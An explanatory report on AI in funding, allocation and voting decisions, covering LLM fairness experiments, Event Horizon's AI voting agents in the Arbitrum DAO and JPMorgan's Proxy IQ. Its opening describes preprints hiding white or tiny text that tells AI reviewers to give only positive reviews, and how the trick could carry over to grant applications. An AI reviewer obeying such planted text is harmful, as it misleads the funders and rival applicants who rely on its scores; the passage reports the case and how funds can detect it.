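Applicants soon adapt to AI reviewers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported that 17 research preprints, papers posted online before formal review, contained hidden instructions telling AI reviewers, for example, to give only a positive review. The authors had used white or tiny type, which people overlook but software reads. One author defended the practice as a response to lazy reviewers who use AI where conferences forbid it.

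The same trick could work on a grant application. Thelwall and colleagues had to convert most of their applications from PDF to plain text before a model could read them. This conversion usually discards the text's colour and size, so a hidden sentence looks like any other to the model. A fund can find hidden text by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page.

Applicants can practise on a model far more often than on a human jury, and this is hard to prevent. Anyone can give a model the published criteria and a draft, ask for a score, and revise until the score rises. The revised application may be better, or it may only score better with that model. Since the models in TASTE overvalued answers that kept closely to the question, repeating the wording of the call might be enough to move an application up a few places.

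AI also makes applications easier to write, so funders receive more of them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded in 2025 by limiting each lead researcher to six applications a year and refusing applications that AI had substantially written.

### What funders allow

Most funders still do not use models to decide which proposals to fund. The handbook by Newman-Griffis and colleagues includes five case studies, and only La Caixa's is about scoring proposals before review. The Swiss National Science Foundation, for example, uses machine learning to match applications with reviewers, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation uses AI to identify the results of research it has helped fund. A poor match wastes a reviewer's time, but the funder can replace the reviewer before anyone loses a grant.

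Confidentiality is a separate concern, because applications contain unpublished ideas. In 2023 the NIH prohibited its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write reviews. UK Research and Innovation insisted on an isolated computer for the Thelwall study for the same reason, but this requirement excludes the strongest commercial models, which run on their developers' servers.

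Stanford Impact Labs tells applicants about its AI system and lets them opt out, so it has a better claim to a mandate than the officials who cancelled the humanities grants had. Applicants may still worry that opting out looks suspicious.

Solaun Boada (2026), in *Governing AI-assisted evaluation in public innovation funding*, proposes using AI to check formal eligibility, such as whether a company met the deadline or has paid its taxes, because anyone can check the answer. AI is less suited to judging merit, and between the two is a grey area where someone has to interpret the rules. Lane and colleagues similarly suggest letting a model screen on factual criteria before people see the entries. But in their own data, people working alone passed 41% of the entries that GPT-4 had failed on a supposedly factual criterion, so a fund would need to find out who was right before letting such rejections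 stand.

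## How language models divide money when they decide alone

A grant reviewer usually applies published criteria, but a model told only to divide something fairly has to choose its own. A fair division could mean giving everyone the same, protecting whoever has least, or making sure nobody prefers someone else's share. Researchers have studied what models do in this situation, mostly using artificial problems small enough that the researchers can work out the consequences of every choice.

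### A mayor with twelve workers

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), each model acts as the mayor of a small town and hands out tasks one at a time to twelve workers, which are smaller language models of very different ability. The tasks are mathematics problems and factual questions that take several steps to answer. Workers earn a commission for every task, right or wrong, so the mayor divides the town's income by dividing the tasks. After each round the mayor sees every worker's record and the town's efficiency and inequality. The mayor's instructions are to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", with no weights set for the two.

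Efficiency is the number of correct answers divided by the computing cost. For equality, Shi and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If worker *i* has received *x*ᵢ tasks, there are *n* workers and the average is *x̄*, then

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*)

and the final score is (1 − *G*) × efficiency. If six of the twelve workers share all the tasks equally and the other six get none, 1 − *G* is 0.5.

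Shi and colleagues tested 20 models released between March and September 2025 on 63 sequences of 50 tasks each. They also ran a few simple rules on the same sequences.

| Who allocates | Equality (1 − *G*) | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| Rule: one of the workers with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025), the best model | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
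| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 0.53 | 48 | 24.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 0.44 | 47 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning (August 2025), the worst model | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |

The first two rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian, meaning that they favour total output over equality. That label seems too generous. Compared with random choice, GPT-5 halved equality and raised efficiency by about 30%, whereas the rule that followed past returns more than tripled efficiency.

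The models' reliance on test scores may explain part of this. Each worker started with a profile of scores on five standard tests, which left out how much the worker cost to run. Some models kept favouring the high scorers even after the results were in. The number of tasks that xAI's Grok 4 gave each worker correlated at 0.88 with the profiles but only 0.26 with actual returns. For DeepSeek-V3, the correlations were 0.56 and 0.76.

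The ranking also depends on the decision to multiply equality by efficiency. A town that cared only about output would rank Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS first among the models and the equal-shares rule below most of them.

### Threats, rewards and shorter answers

Shi and colleagues then added persuasive messages to the instructions of ten models. Promising a reward for equal distribution and threatening a penalty for inequality each raised the equality score by 0.08 on average. Efficiency fell by 7 points with the reward and 6 with the threat. Appeals to social norms or to fairness as a value had less than half the effect on equality. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted most strongly to the threat. Its equality score rose by 0.23 and its efficiency fell by about 18 points.

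A model has no salary to lose, so the threat probably worked by making clear which of the two goals mattered more. If so, the models did what the new text implied, and the problem was that the original prompt didn't say how to weigh the goals. The operator wrote the persuasive text in these tests, so they don't show how much an applicant could change the allocation by including such text in an application.

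Less meaningful changes also affected the results. When the models had to explain each choice in a single sentence, eight of nine distributed the work less equally, though efficiency rose for only five. A fund that shortened its model's answers to save money could unintentionally change who gets paid.

### Three people, three goods and five units of money

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), Hosseini and Khanna compared models with people on ten problems from a 2007 questionnaire. They gave each problem 100 times to four models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. In one problem, three people value three goods as follows.

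| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

There are also 5 units of money, each worth 1 to everybody. The goods can't be split, though the decision-maker may throw one away. The prompt asks for the fairest division and adds that no answer is correct or incorrect.

| Division | Value to persons 1, 2 and 3 | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude | Llama |
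|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares: A to 1, B and the money to 2, C to 3 | 45, 45, 45 | 55% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| No envy: A to 1, B to 2, C and the money to 3 | 45, 40, 50 | 13% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Highest total: B to 2, A and C to 3, money to anyone | 5, 40, 95 if 1 gets the money | 5% | 16% | 14% | 6% | 8% |
| Anything else | | 27% | 76% | 80% | 94% | 92% |

In the first division everyone values their own share at 45, and no other division leaves the worst-off person with more. Person 3 would still rather have good A, which she values at 50. Giving her the money instead brings her to 50 and ends the envy, but person 2 drops to 40. The third division has a total value of 140, only 5 more than the others, and leaves person 1 with almost nothing.

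Most people used the money to close the gap, and the models rarely did. Across all ten problems, people chose the least unequal division 31% of the time and the models 7% to 9%. The models chose the division with the highest total 17% to 36% of the time, compared with 12% for people. They were closer to people in how often they avoided envy, and Claude avoided it slightly more often than people did.

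The failure with money is clearer in another problem, where two people both value one good at 60 and another at 40, and there are 50 units of money to divide. Three of the four models split the money evenly, which left one person with 85 and the other with 65. Giving 15 to the person with the better good and 35 to the other would have left both with 75.

### Choosing from a menu

When Hosseini and Khanna offered a short list of divisions instead, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems. Claude did so more than 70% of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama still almost never chose it.

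Proposing a division is much harder than comparing a few. In the three-person problem, each of the three goods can go to one of three people or to nobody, and there are 21 ways to hand out all the money in whole units, so there are 4³ × 21 = 1,344 possible divisions. The models took a shortcut by giving goods one by one to people who valued them highly, which works well for reaching the highest total but poorly for reaching equality. Some answers also contained simple errors, such as comparing two values incorrectly.

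Tests with explicit instructions confirmed that the models failed partly because of arithmetic. When told to make everyone's share equally valuable in the three-person problem, GPT-4o succeeded 37% of the time and no other model more than 7%. When told to maximise the total, Claude succeeded 98% of the time. Newer models are far better at mathematics, so this part of the result is probably out of date.

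The models' default aim may have lasted longer. When the prompt asked for the "most desirable" allocation, or just for an allocation, all four models moved towards the highest total. The little weight they gave to equality came from the word "fairest" in the prompt.

A fund could use ordinary software to list the divisions that satisfy each principle and let a model, or its own board, choose among them. Whoever writes the list then holds much of the power. Hosseini and Khanna built their lists from the most common human answers, so people had already found the options. They also found that changing the order of the goods or the people could change which division a model chose, so a fund should shuffle the list and ask the model again.

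### Twelve models and 168 United Nations posts

Real appointments have no correct answer to calculate. The UN Human Rights Council appoints independent experts to monitor particular countries or subjects. GQUAL Campaign's *Inside the 61st Session of the Human Rights Council* (2026) counts 341 applicants for 17 vacancies early this year. Representatives of five states, one from each region, interview candidates, according to the advocacy group ISHR.

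*AI as UNHRC decision-maker* compares the choices of twelve language models with 168 past selections. The models picked candidates about as well qualified as the human panels' choices, judging by six documented attributes such as UN experience, legal work and languages. But they had their own preferences about region and gender, most clearly for Latin American candidates. In a hiring test, *Once Upon a Team* (2026), models choosing members of software teams also favoured some groups, preferring candidates from Nigeria and disfavouring people who used they/them pronouns.

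A majority vote of all twelve models agreed with the human panels half as often as the best single model did. The models shared many leanings, so the vote reinforced those leanings instead of cancelling them out.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vote, because the best of twelve models is easy to identify only after seeing the results. Memory may also have helped the best model. Some models could name up to 76% of the real appointees without seeing a list of candidates. This could easily raise their agreement with the panels, although it had no effect on how well qualified their choices were. Disagreement is also not always an error, since five governments may choose for reasons that have little to do with merit.

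Asking one model to play a whole committee doesn't solve the problem either. In 46% of competitions, the simulated committee chose a different winner than the same model chose directly, mainly because the simulated members voted for candidates of their own region or gender.

### When a panel of models helps

Models also agree with one another too readily, according to other work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that on all seven tests with graded scores, model judges agreed more with each other than with the reference scores. On at least five, even the two judges that agreed least were closer to each other than any judge was to the reference. A fund that treated agreement among models as a sign of accuracy would be too confident.

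But a panel of models can work. *DistressBench* (2026), which grades AI replies to people in crisis, tested all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models and chose Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The panel's agreement with clinicians was 0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.64 on a similar measure. The panel's figure is probably a little high, because it comes from the same cases used to choose the panel. Several other panels did almost as well.

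Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee a diverse panel. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) uses nine models from eight laboratories to rate political positions, and warns that their diversity needs testing because they learned from much of the same text. A fund could test a panel with a spot check, using half of the sample to choose the panel and the other half to see whether it beats its best member. If it doesn't, the extra models add cost and a false sense of security.

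### A model that only runs the discussion

A model can influence how money is divided even when people make every decision. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two Google DeepMind studies in which 879 people divided $7,200 among nine charities. They worked in groups of three. In each of three rounds they saw three charities, proposed a division individually, discussed it by text for five minutes and then gave a final division. Groups that agreed more had more influence on the real payout.

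The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared two styles of facilitation with having no facilitator. In one style, Gemini summarised the discussion. In the other, it asked questions when the discussion stalled or ended too soon. Both studies took place in November 2025.

Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but it changed where some of the money went. Groups with the questioning facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without a facilitator, and groups with the summarising facilitator gave it 3.8 points less. A shift of 5.5 points is substantial, since three charities shared each round's budget and the average share was therefore 33%. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis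 and looked at all nine charities, but differences this clear are unlikely to be due to chance.

In the transcripts, facilitators often restated the splits that participants had proposed, including unusual ones. This may explain the result, because a number that a neutral party repeats can become the starting point for everyone else. It could happen even if no facilitator had a view about women's charities.

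Participants preferred having a facilitator, often because they felt it included everyone. Yet the balance of who spoke did not improve, and average ratings of feeling heard, collected after each round, were 4.4 out of 5 with a facilitator and 4.5 without. A fund that only asked users whether they liked such a tool would miss the change in the payout. It could detect the change by running some meetings without the tool and comparing the payouts.

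### Whether people want an algorithm to redistribute

*Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an online experiment in which either a person or an algorithm could redistribute money among participants. Most participants preferred the algorithm, whereas earlier research had mostly found the opposite. The results first appeared in March 2022, before ChatGPT, so the participants were not choosing a chatbot.

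Their preference did not guarantee that they would like the outcome. Luhan explains in a University of Portsmouth statement that people rated a decision mainly by their own gains and their own ideas of fairness. According to the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2022), they accepted decisions based on a fairness principle other than their own but reacted strongly against decisions that followed no fairness principle.

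In Hosseini and Khanna's ten problems, 28% of Gemini's answers were neither fair nor efficient by any of the definitions tested, about twice the rate for people and for the other three models. A fund can reduce this risk by choosing a principle before the model divides the money, then checking each division against it. The check takes only a few sums.

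## AI agents voting in the Arbitrum DAO

An AI agent that votes for someone needs information about that person's preferences, whereas a model that divides money can follow a principle chosen in advance. In early 2025 a team called Event Horizon began using a two-minute questionnaire to collect people's preferences and letting AI agents vote accordingly in the Arbitrum DAO, which governs a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. Each ARB token carries one vote, and holders can lend their votes to delegates, who may be individuals or firms.

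### Seven million borrowed votes

Event Horizon began without AI. In September 2024 the DAO's members agreed to lend it the votes of 7,000,000 ARB from their treasury for one year, which made it roughly the 15th largest delegate. Event Horizon's proposal, *Delegate to Voter Enfranchisement Pool* (2024), argued that someone with $500 of ARB has no reason to vote because so few tokens make no difference, and the borrowed votes were meant to give small holders a reason.

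Anyone who passed a Gitcoin Passport identity check could claim a free voter pass. Pass holders voted among themselves, and the pool then cast all seven million votes for the winning side. If only ten people voted, each controlled a tenth of those votes, so low turnout was supposed to attract more voters. The team received 200,000 ARB, then worth about $100,000, and promised to report twice a year on measures such as the number of voters. A committee called the MSS held the borrowed tokens. According to Event Horizon's *Delegate to a public access, public good citizen enfranchisement pool*, the committee could make the pool abstain, or return the tokens if the members voted to do so.

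Few people voted. A delegate critical of the project recalled on the DAO's forum that the team had expected more than 2,600 voters. Event Horizon (2024) reported an average of about 15 in October and 18 in December, although 610 people held passes by then. The same delegate found that many of those who voted were already delegates. The team concluded that it had given people a reason to vote but had not made voting easier. A conscientious voter had to follow long forum threads, sit through video calls and then vote twice on the same proposal, all without pay.

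### How an agent voted

The agents were meant to remove that work. Event Horizon described each user as an emperor and the agent as a consul who acts on the emperor's general wishes. In practice it worked like this:

1. The user answered a few questions about priorities, such as more revenue for the DAO, funding for public goods or decentralisation.
2. When a proposal came up, the agent received those preferences and the proposal's text. The team soon added the forum discussion, so that the agent would also see objections to the proposal.
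3. The agent chose a vote and wrote a rationale, which its user could read.
4. The user could preview the vote, tell the agent to vote differently or change the preferences in a chat.
5. Event Horizon counted the agents' votes, and the whole pool went to the winning side.

In the half-year report, Event Horizon stated that voters per proposal had risen from about 10 to 150 in two weeks.

The published rationales suggest that the agents used their users' preferences. On a proposal for a peer-support network for new projects, agents cited long-term growth of the community in 78 votes. They cast twelve votes against it because it offered no quick gain in the token's value, according to Event Horizon. Those twelve users might not have agreed, since a holder who wants revenue might still support a cheap network that attracts new businesses.

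The override did not work for everyone at first. One user asked for step-by-step instructions after failing in every attempt.

### Fake voters and close votes

Around the time the agents arrived, someone used fake accounts to influence a pool ballot in which about 30 accounts voted. Event Horizon thought the culprit was probably a delegate playing a prank, and blamed an identity check that was too easy to pass. The pool was a tempting target for this kind of attack, known as a Sybil attack, because its votes came from tokens worth about $3.5 million and 16 fake accounts could outvote 15 real people.

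The team responded by routing all votes through the agents, which it could freeze. It planned to track users' IP addresses, block services that hide them, and compare users' chats with their agents for signs of a common author. It also gave the MSS more time to veto a suspicious result. These measures gave Event Horizon a lot of control, since it could read each user's reasons for voting and suspend their agent. It promised to explain any freeze publicly and hear appeals. The team accepted this centralisation because it considered access to the pool a free privilege.

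Event Horizon also argued that the agents themselves made the pool safer, since an attacker would have to outnumber 150 of them instead of 15 people. That is true, but agents also make each fake voter easier to run. Running a fake voter by hand means reading and clicking for every proposal, whereas a fake agent needs one set-up and then votes indefinitely. A language model could also write 150 different-sounding conversations.

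Controlling the pool involved choosing which votes it took part in, as well as how votes were counted. In *Event Horizon Updates*, a delegate noticed that an election to an oversight body was missing from the team's voting page. The delegate assumed the team had decided this and asked why, what the criteria were for leaving the pool out of a vote, and whether it had happened before.

To calm fears about the pool's size, Event Horizon offered to abstain from contentious votes that the pool was likely to decide. This would have limited the damage from fake voters or bad agents, but it would also have defeated the purpose of the loan, because the members had lent the tokens to give small holders influence over outcomes. Under the offer, the pool would mainly have helped proposals reach a quorum, the minimum participation for a valid result, because the DAO counts abstentions towards it.

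### Does it matter who presses the button?

Event Horizon defended the agents by arguing that "there is no meaningful distinction to be drawn by who presses a button". It asked whether a DAO would rather have ten people voting by hand or 10,000 agents that match their users' preferences 90% of the time.

The arithmetic gives the team a good case, provided that the agents' mistakes are independent. Suppose 45% of 10,000 users favour a proposal, so it should fail. Ten users chosen at random would still produce a majority in favour 26% of the time and a tie 23% of the time. If all 10,000 use agents, and each agent has a 10% chance of voting against its user's wishes, the expected share in favour is

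0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46

and the proposal almost certainly fails, as it should. But suppose the agents make the same number of mistakes and every mistake turns an opponent into a supporter. The share in favour is then

0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55

and the proposal passes against the users' wishes. With correlated errors, 90% accuracy is not enough.

There are signs that the agents' errors were correlated. Event Horizon's *Agentic Governance Initiative [AGI]*, a plan for further tools, lists a lack of differentiation between agents as one of the greatest limitations. Different instructions changed the agents' reasoning only subtly, and the team thought larger differences would require training separate models. The agents also approved most of what they saw. They voted 79 to 17 in favour in one ballot, and 178 of 191 supported the proposal in a survey before another vote. A handful of the 17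 opposing votes were "forced" by outside instruction. If this means users overruled their agents, the override was working by then, and the agents alone had favoured approval even more strongly. The agents didn't always vote alike, though. In late 2025, 385 votes in *AGV - 2026 Council Elections* were spread over six candidates, and the leader got 40%.

It is unknown how often the agents voted as their users wanted, because the 90% was only an assumption. The team planned to ask users after votes whether they agreed, but its half-year report included no results from these questions. The team also planned to treat continued use as a sign of satisfaction. This is poor evidence, because an agent keeps voting until its owner stops it, even if the owner has forgotten about it. Event Horizon relied on agents continuing to vote by default when it argued that honest users' agents would keep outnumbering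 an attacker's.

The team could easily have spot-checked the agents by asking 50 users to vote on several proposals before seeing their agents' choices, then comparing the votes. Researchers have made a similar comparison between models' votes and people's in 363 real elections. The check would also have needed a baseline, since an agent that approves everything will often agree with users who support most proposals.

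Even when an agent voted as its user wanted, the pool could cast that user's share of the votes for the other side. Event Horizon told members that each voter represented about 43,000 ARB, but the pool cast all its votes for whichever side won its internal ballot. In the 79 to 17 ballot, the opponents' share was about 1.24 million votes, which the pool also cast in favour. The team later proposed software that would split the votes in proportion. AI did not cause this flaw, since the pool had worked the same way when people voted by hand.

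The published reasons do not always explain the pool's choices either. The pool voted against a plan to diversify the treasury, even though the reasons Event Horizon summarised were mostly supportive, with two objections. Votes without a stated reason might account for this, but Event Horizon did not mention any in its summary.

### What the members had agreed to

The 2024 proposal referred to small "citizen voters" and their collective thinking but did not mention AI agents. On the forum in December 2024, the team raised the idea of using agents and said it wanted to work out the details with the community. It announced the transition only after the agents had started voting.

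One delegate called this unacceptable and asked for a new vote. He argued that the experiment had shown that most people are not interested in governance, even when they can influence seven million votes. Event Horizon replied that its mission had always been to bring in more voters, and that telling an agent to vote yes is no different from clicking "yes".

That comparison holds when a user gives an instruction on a particular proposal. But if a user answers a questionnaire in March and never returns, the agent decides how to vote on a proposal in May. This is the highest of the four steps of delegation between advice and full control.

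The user's permission was also not enough, because the tokens belonged to the whole DAO, whose members had lent them on the understanding that people would decide how to use them. Someone who lets an agent vote with her own tokens needs nobody else's consent. The change from people to agents was easy to overlook because the agreed measure counted "voters", which can include agents. In *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance*, Shreves proposes that the terms of any such grant name human participation as the target.

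### The vote to cut the pool

In May 2025 L2BEAT, a research group that is also a delegate, asked the DAO's members to decide whether to adjust the pool's voting power. L2BEAT's *[RFC] Proposal to Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool* argued that the experiment had not brought in the many small voters that were promised, and that the move to agents was a good idea but needed the DAO's approval. L2BEAT chose 100,000 ARB as the middle option because a pool of that size could take part but would be unlikely to swing a vote. Event Horizon supported the proposal, and its own pool also voted on it.

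| Option | ARB cast in the DAO's vote | Share | Votes inside the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: accept the agents and keep 7,000,000 ARB | 1.0 million | 0.5% | 25 |
| B: accept the agents and cut the pool to 100,000 ARB | 139.1 million | 69.8% | 189 |
| C: end the experiment | 15.8 million | 7.9% | 3 |
| Abstain | 43.5 million | 21.8% | 1 |

Voting on L2BEAT's proposal, *Adjust the Voting Power of the Arbitrum Community Pool*, closed on 5 June. Option B gave the agents the approval they had lacked but cut their voting power to one-seventieth of what it had been. The pool cast most of its own votes for giving up almost all of its power. This might show that the agents were not protecting themselves, or only that they followed a well-argued proposal that their makers supported.

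The debate left some doubt about who controlled the agents. SEEDGov, another delegate, raised the question because 187 agents were active although barely 18 people had voted in December. The gap could be innocent, since a two-minute set-up attracts people who would never read a proposal. But Entropy, a firm that had followed the programme, also found low participation and weak protection against fake accounts. It abstained because of the timing, just before a separate vote on the DAO's quorum.

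An update in the proposal's forum thread confirmed that the MSS had started returning 6,900,000 ARB to the treasury. Shreves writes that the delegation expired around September 2025, when its year was up, but Arbitrum Foundation's *MSS handover reporting* lists the remaining 100,000 ARB in Event Horizon's wallet on both 1 September and 31 December 2025. The Foundation's later *MSS handover reporting* (2026) shows the same amount on 1 April 2026 and nothing on 30 June, because the tokens had gone back to the treasury in between. The loan therefore outlasted its original year by more than six months. Shreves also credits the agents with more than $204 million in votes, but that figure was a running total across several DAOs, and Event Horizon had already reported it in October 2024, before it had any agents.

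By the time the last tokens went back, hardly anyone was voting in the pool.

| Date | Votes per ballot in the pool | Votes lent by the DAO |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about 15 | 7,000,000 |
| December 2024 | about 18 | 7,000,000 |
| Early 2025, two weeks after the switch | about 150 | 7,000,000 |
| June 2025 | 218 | 7,000,000 |
| September 2025 | 381 | 100,000 |
| December 2025 | 385 | 100,000 |
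| February 2026 | 1 | 100,000 |
| March 2026 | 2 | 100,000 |

The September figure comes from Event Horizon's *Transfer 8,500 ETH from the Treasury*, and the last two come from *DVP Quorum for ArbitrumDAO* and *Automate the Consolidation of Idle Funds*. 384 people are unlikely to have separately decided to leave in the ten weeks after December. It is more likely that the agents stopped running. If so, the earlier count mostly measured whether a service was switched on.

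### The danger of low turnout

The agents' defenders were trying to solve a real problem. When few people vote, a DAO is cheap to take over, and the attacker can gain control of the whole treasury. Shreves gives the example of a DAO where 15% of all tokens vote, so an attacker needs only about 7.65% of the supply to control the result. This assumes that the attacker's tokens are among the 15%. If they are on top of it, and the 15% all vote against him, he needs more than 15%.

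Low turnout can also block ordinary business. In May 2025 the Arbitrum DAO was about to lower its quorum for constitutional changes from 5% to 4.5% of eligible tokens because it was hard to get enough votes. The delegate JoJo calculated that withdrawing the pool's seven million votes would offset about a quarter of that reduction, so he at first favoured keeping the pool even though he disliked voting agents. He later decided that the two problems were separate and voted for the withdrawal.

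But Event Horizon's agents did not add any tokens to the turnout. The pool cast seven million votes whether 10 or 150 voters took part, so adding agents did not help the DAO reach its quorum. The agents could only spread control of the pool more widely, and only if they faithfully represented different people. For agents to make a takeover more expensive, holders who don't vote would have to let agents vote on their behalf with the tokens they hold.

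We should also compare an agent with what its user would do without it, which is usually not vote. A busy token holder who doesn't vote leaves the decision to large delegates whose interests may differ from hers. Even a mediocre agent could represent her better than they do, and one that works in her language could help her follow a debate in English. She can also correct the agent's written reasons for its vote.

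### Near's delegates and Buterin's stewards

Others have proposed similar agents to cast token holders' votes. The Near Foundation, which supports the Near blockchain, planned to move from AI assistants to AI delegates and eventually to an "AI CEO". In February 2026 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed personal agents that would learn from each user's past actions and vote in DAOs on the user's behalf. He hoped to counter voter apathy and make DAOs less dependent on large holders, according to BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*.

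Personal agents mostly avoid the consent problem from Arbitrum, because each holder authorises an agent to use only her own tokens. But the agent still may not vote as she would. BeTrueCore objects that such an agent interprets a person's values, whereas voting should let her express them directly. It proposes encrypted ballots that people cast themselves, with AI limited to reading. BeTrueCore is promoting its own design, which nobody has built, but its objection has some merit. An agent trained on past votes will also copy those that its user cast under pressure or without much thought. Personal agents are meant to help people who rarely vote, but those people have the shortest voting records to learn from.

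A delegate on the Arbitrum forum wrote that AI should collect the arguments and leave the decision to people, because people can make mistakes but answer for them. Others feared dependence on one supplier. The founder of x23.ai, a rival company, wanted Arbitrum to divide its votes among several providers and compare them over time, as Optimism was starting to do. Event Horizon declined to make this part of its plan, saying that it built products and did not run grant competitions. Competing agents would at least have shown whether different models vote differently for the same user. Anyone trying to manipulate a vote through the text of a proposal would also have had to fool more than one model.

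Little of this has become a working service. x23.ai, one of the teams Optimism selected, closed in September 2025, saying it needed healthier finances. Tally, which ran voting software for Arbitrum and more than 500 other organisations, closed in March 2026. Shreves blames a shortage of paying customers more than any failure of the models, since DAOs prefer one-off grants to regular fees. Near has gone furthest in solving the funding problem. Its governance body, the House of Stake, draws on new tokens worth 0.5% of the supply each year, so every holder pays for it through dilution. Shreves calls it a credible experiment in introducing AI gradually. GovGPT, an open-source assistant built with an Optimism grant, is still available, but it helps people understand proposals and leaves the voting to them.

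## AI advice and voting on company shares

Company shares carry votes much as ARB tokens do, and most owners leave the voting to someone else. Shareholders elect directors and vote on executive pay, mergers and proposals from other shareholders. When a saver owns shares through a fund, the fund's manager usually votes for her, a form of proxy voting. Large managers have many votes to cast. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) counts 100,672 proposals at 10,182 company meetings in 2025, most of them from the companies' own management. The firm's stewardship team has 31 people, or about 3,250 proposals per person, though portfolio managers and analysts share the work.

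### Two advisers and the investors who follow them

Since 2003, US rules have required fund managers to adopt written voting policies and mutual funds to publish their votes. Most managers could not afford to research thousands of companies, so they bought research and voting recommendations from two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. ISS has more than 3,000 clients and Glass Lewis about 1,300, according to *Why all the Fuss about Proxy Advisors* (Lux, Choe and Terry, 2026). Together the two firms have over 90% of the US market.

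Some clients almost always follow the advice. In 2020, 114 institutional investors with $5 trillion in assets voted with one of the two advisers at least 99.5% of the time. High agreement is normal because about 95% of ballot items are routine. But even if all of these investors' disagreements were on the contentious 5%, they still followed the adviser on at least nine in ten of those items.

It is harder to say how many votes the advice changes, because ISS and its clients may both oppose a bad pay plan for their own reasons. Lux and colleagues cite research that used individual shareholders, who mostly don't see ISS's advice, as a comparison. When ISS opposed management, support fell by 50.7 percentage points among institutions and by 1.8 points among individuals. The comparison is imperfect because individuals may want different things from a company, but such a large gap would be hard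 to explain without ISS's influence. The biggest managers vote more independently of ISS. Where ISS and management disagreed, index funds sided with management 55.5% of the time, and the three largest managers did so even more often.

Critics object that ISS also sells consulting to the companies it rates, and that many investors vote the way a single firm recommends. In 2024 the medical device company AtriCure asked its shareholders to protect its officers from some lawsuits. ISS supported the proposal and Glass Lewis opposed it. Either view was defensible, but Glass Lewis applied one standard policy for clients who probably disagreed with each other.

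### What Proxy IQ does

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm announced that it would stop relying on either adviser for votes at US companies. The Daily Upside quotes an internal memo introducing Proxy IQ, an AI tool that analyses data from more than 3,000 annual company meetings. *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the tool also manages the voting and gives recommendations to portfolio managers.

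Accounts differ on who makes the final decision. The law firm Paul, Weiss wrote that JPMorgan would rely on AI tools to make voting decisions. In JPMorgan's own documents, AI has a smaller role: it helps assess filings, collect data and summarise research. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) divides the decisions as follows.

| Kind of vote | Who or what decides |
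|---|---|
| A written guideline prescribes the vote | The guideline, unless staff override it and record why |
| Case by case, similar to earlier votes | The official in charge of proxy voting, with the stewardship team |
| Case by case, needing closer attention | Portfolio managers, sometimes with review by a committee |
| Conflicts of interest, and some index funds | An outside voting service |

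On this account, Proxy IQ advises on the difficult votes and people decide them. In one such vote, at the energy company Phillips 66 in 2025, before the change, JPMorgan's staff met both the company and an activist investor who wanted to break it up. They then backed two of the activist's four candidates, because they wanted more refinery expertise on the board but not a break-up. A model could summarise the filings for a case like this, but the staff got some of their information from the meetings.

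Proxy IQ may still have a lot of influence. The JPMorgan staff who decide votes at US companies now use only in-house research, so they have no outside analyst's report that could reveal a mistake in a summary. JPMorgan had already stopped showing them the advisers' recommendations in 2025, to keep their judgement independent. If Proxy IQ now shows them its own recommendation, it could bring back the influence JPMorgan wanted to remove. In the MIT Solve experiment, even recommendations given without reasons swayed the screeners.

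Some reports exaggerate how much money is involved. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, says JPMorgan's asset-management arm has more than $7 trillion in client assets, and others have taken this as the value of the shares that AI will vote. That figure is close to the total for JPMorgan's whole asset and wealth business. The asset-management arm has $4.3 trillion, of which about $1.3 trillion is in its equities category. Some of that is invested in companies outside the US, where staff may still read outside research.

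### The 2026 voting season

JPMorgan's stewardship report covers votes cast in 2025, so it can't show what Proxy IQ changed. But because mutual funds publish their votes, researchers can compare how JPMorgan's funds voted on similar proposals before and after the switch.

Figures for the whole market are mixed. *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026) reports that average support for shareholder proposals rose to 27.9%. But EIN Presswire's *2026 Proxy Season Review* reports that only 21 of 217 shareholder proposals on governance passed, compared with 41 of 170 the year before, and that average support for executive pay reached 92%, the highest in three seasons. None of these figures isolates the effect of AI. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, had also largely stopped ruling on which proposals companies could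 leave off the ballot, which changed what shareholders voted on.

### Wells Fargo and the regulators

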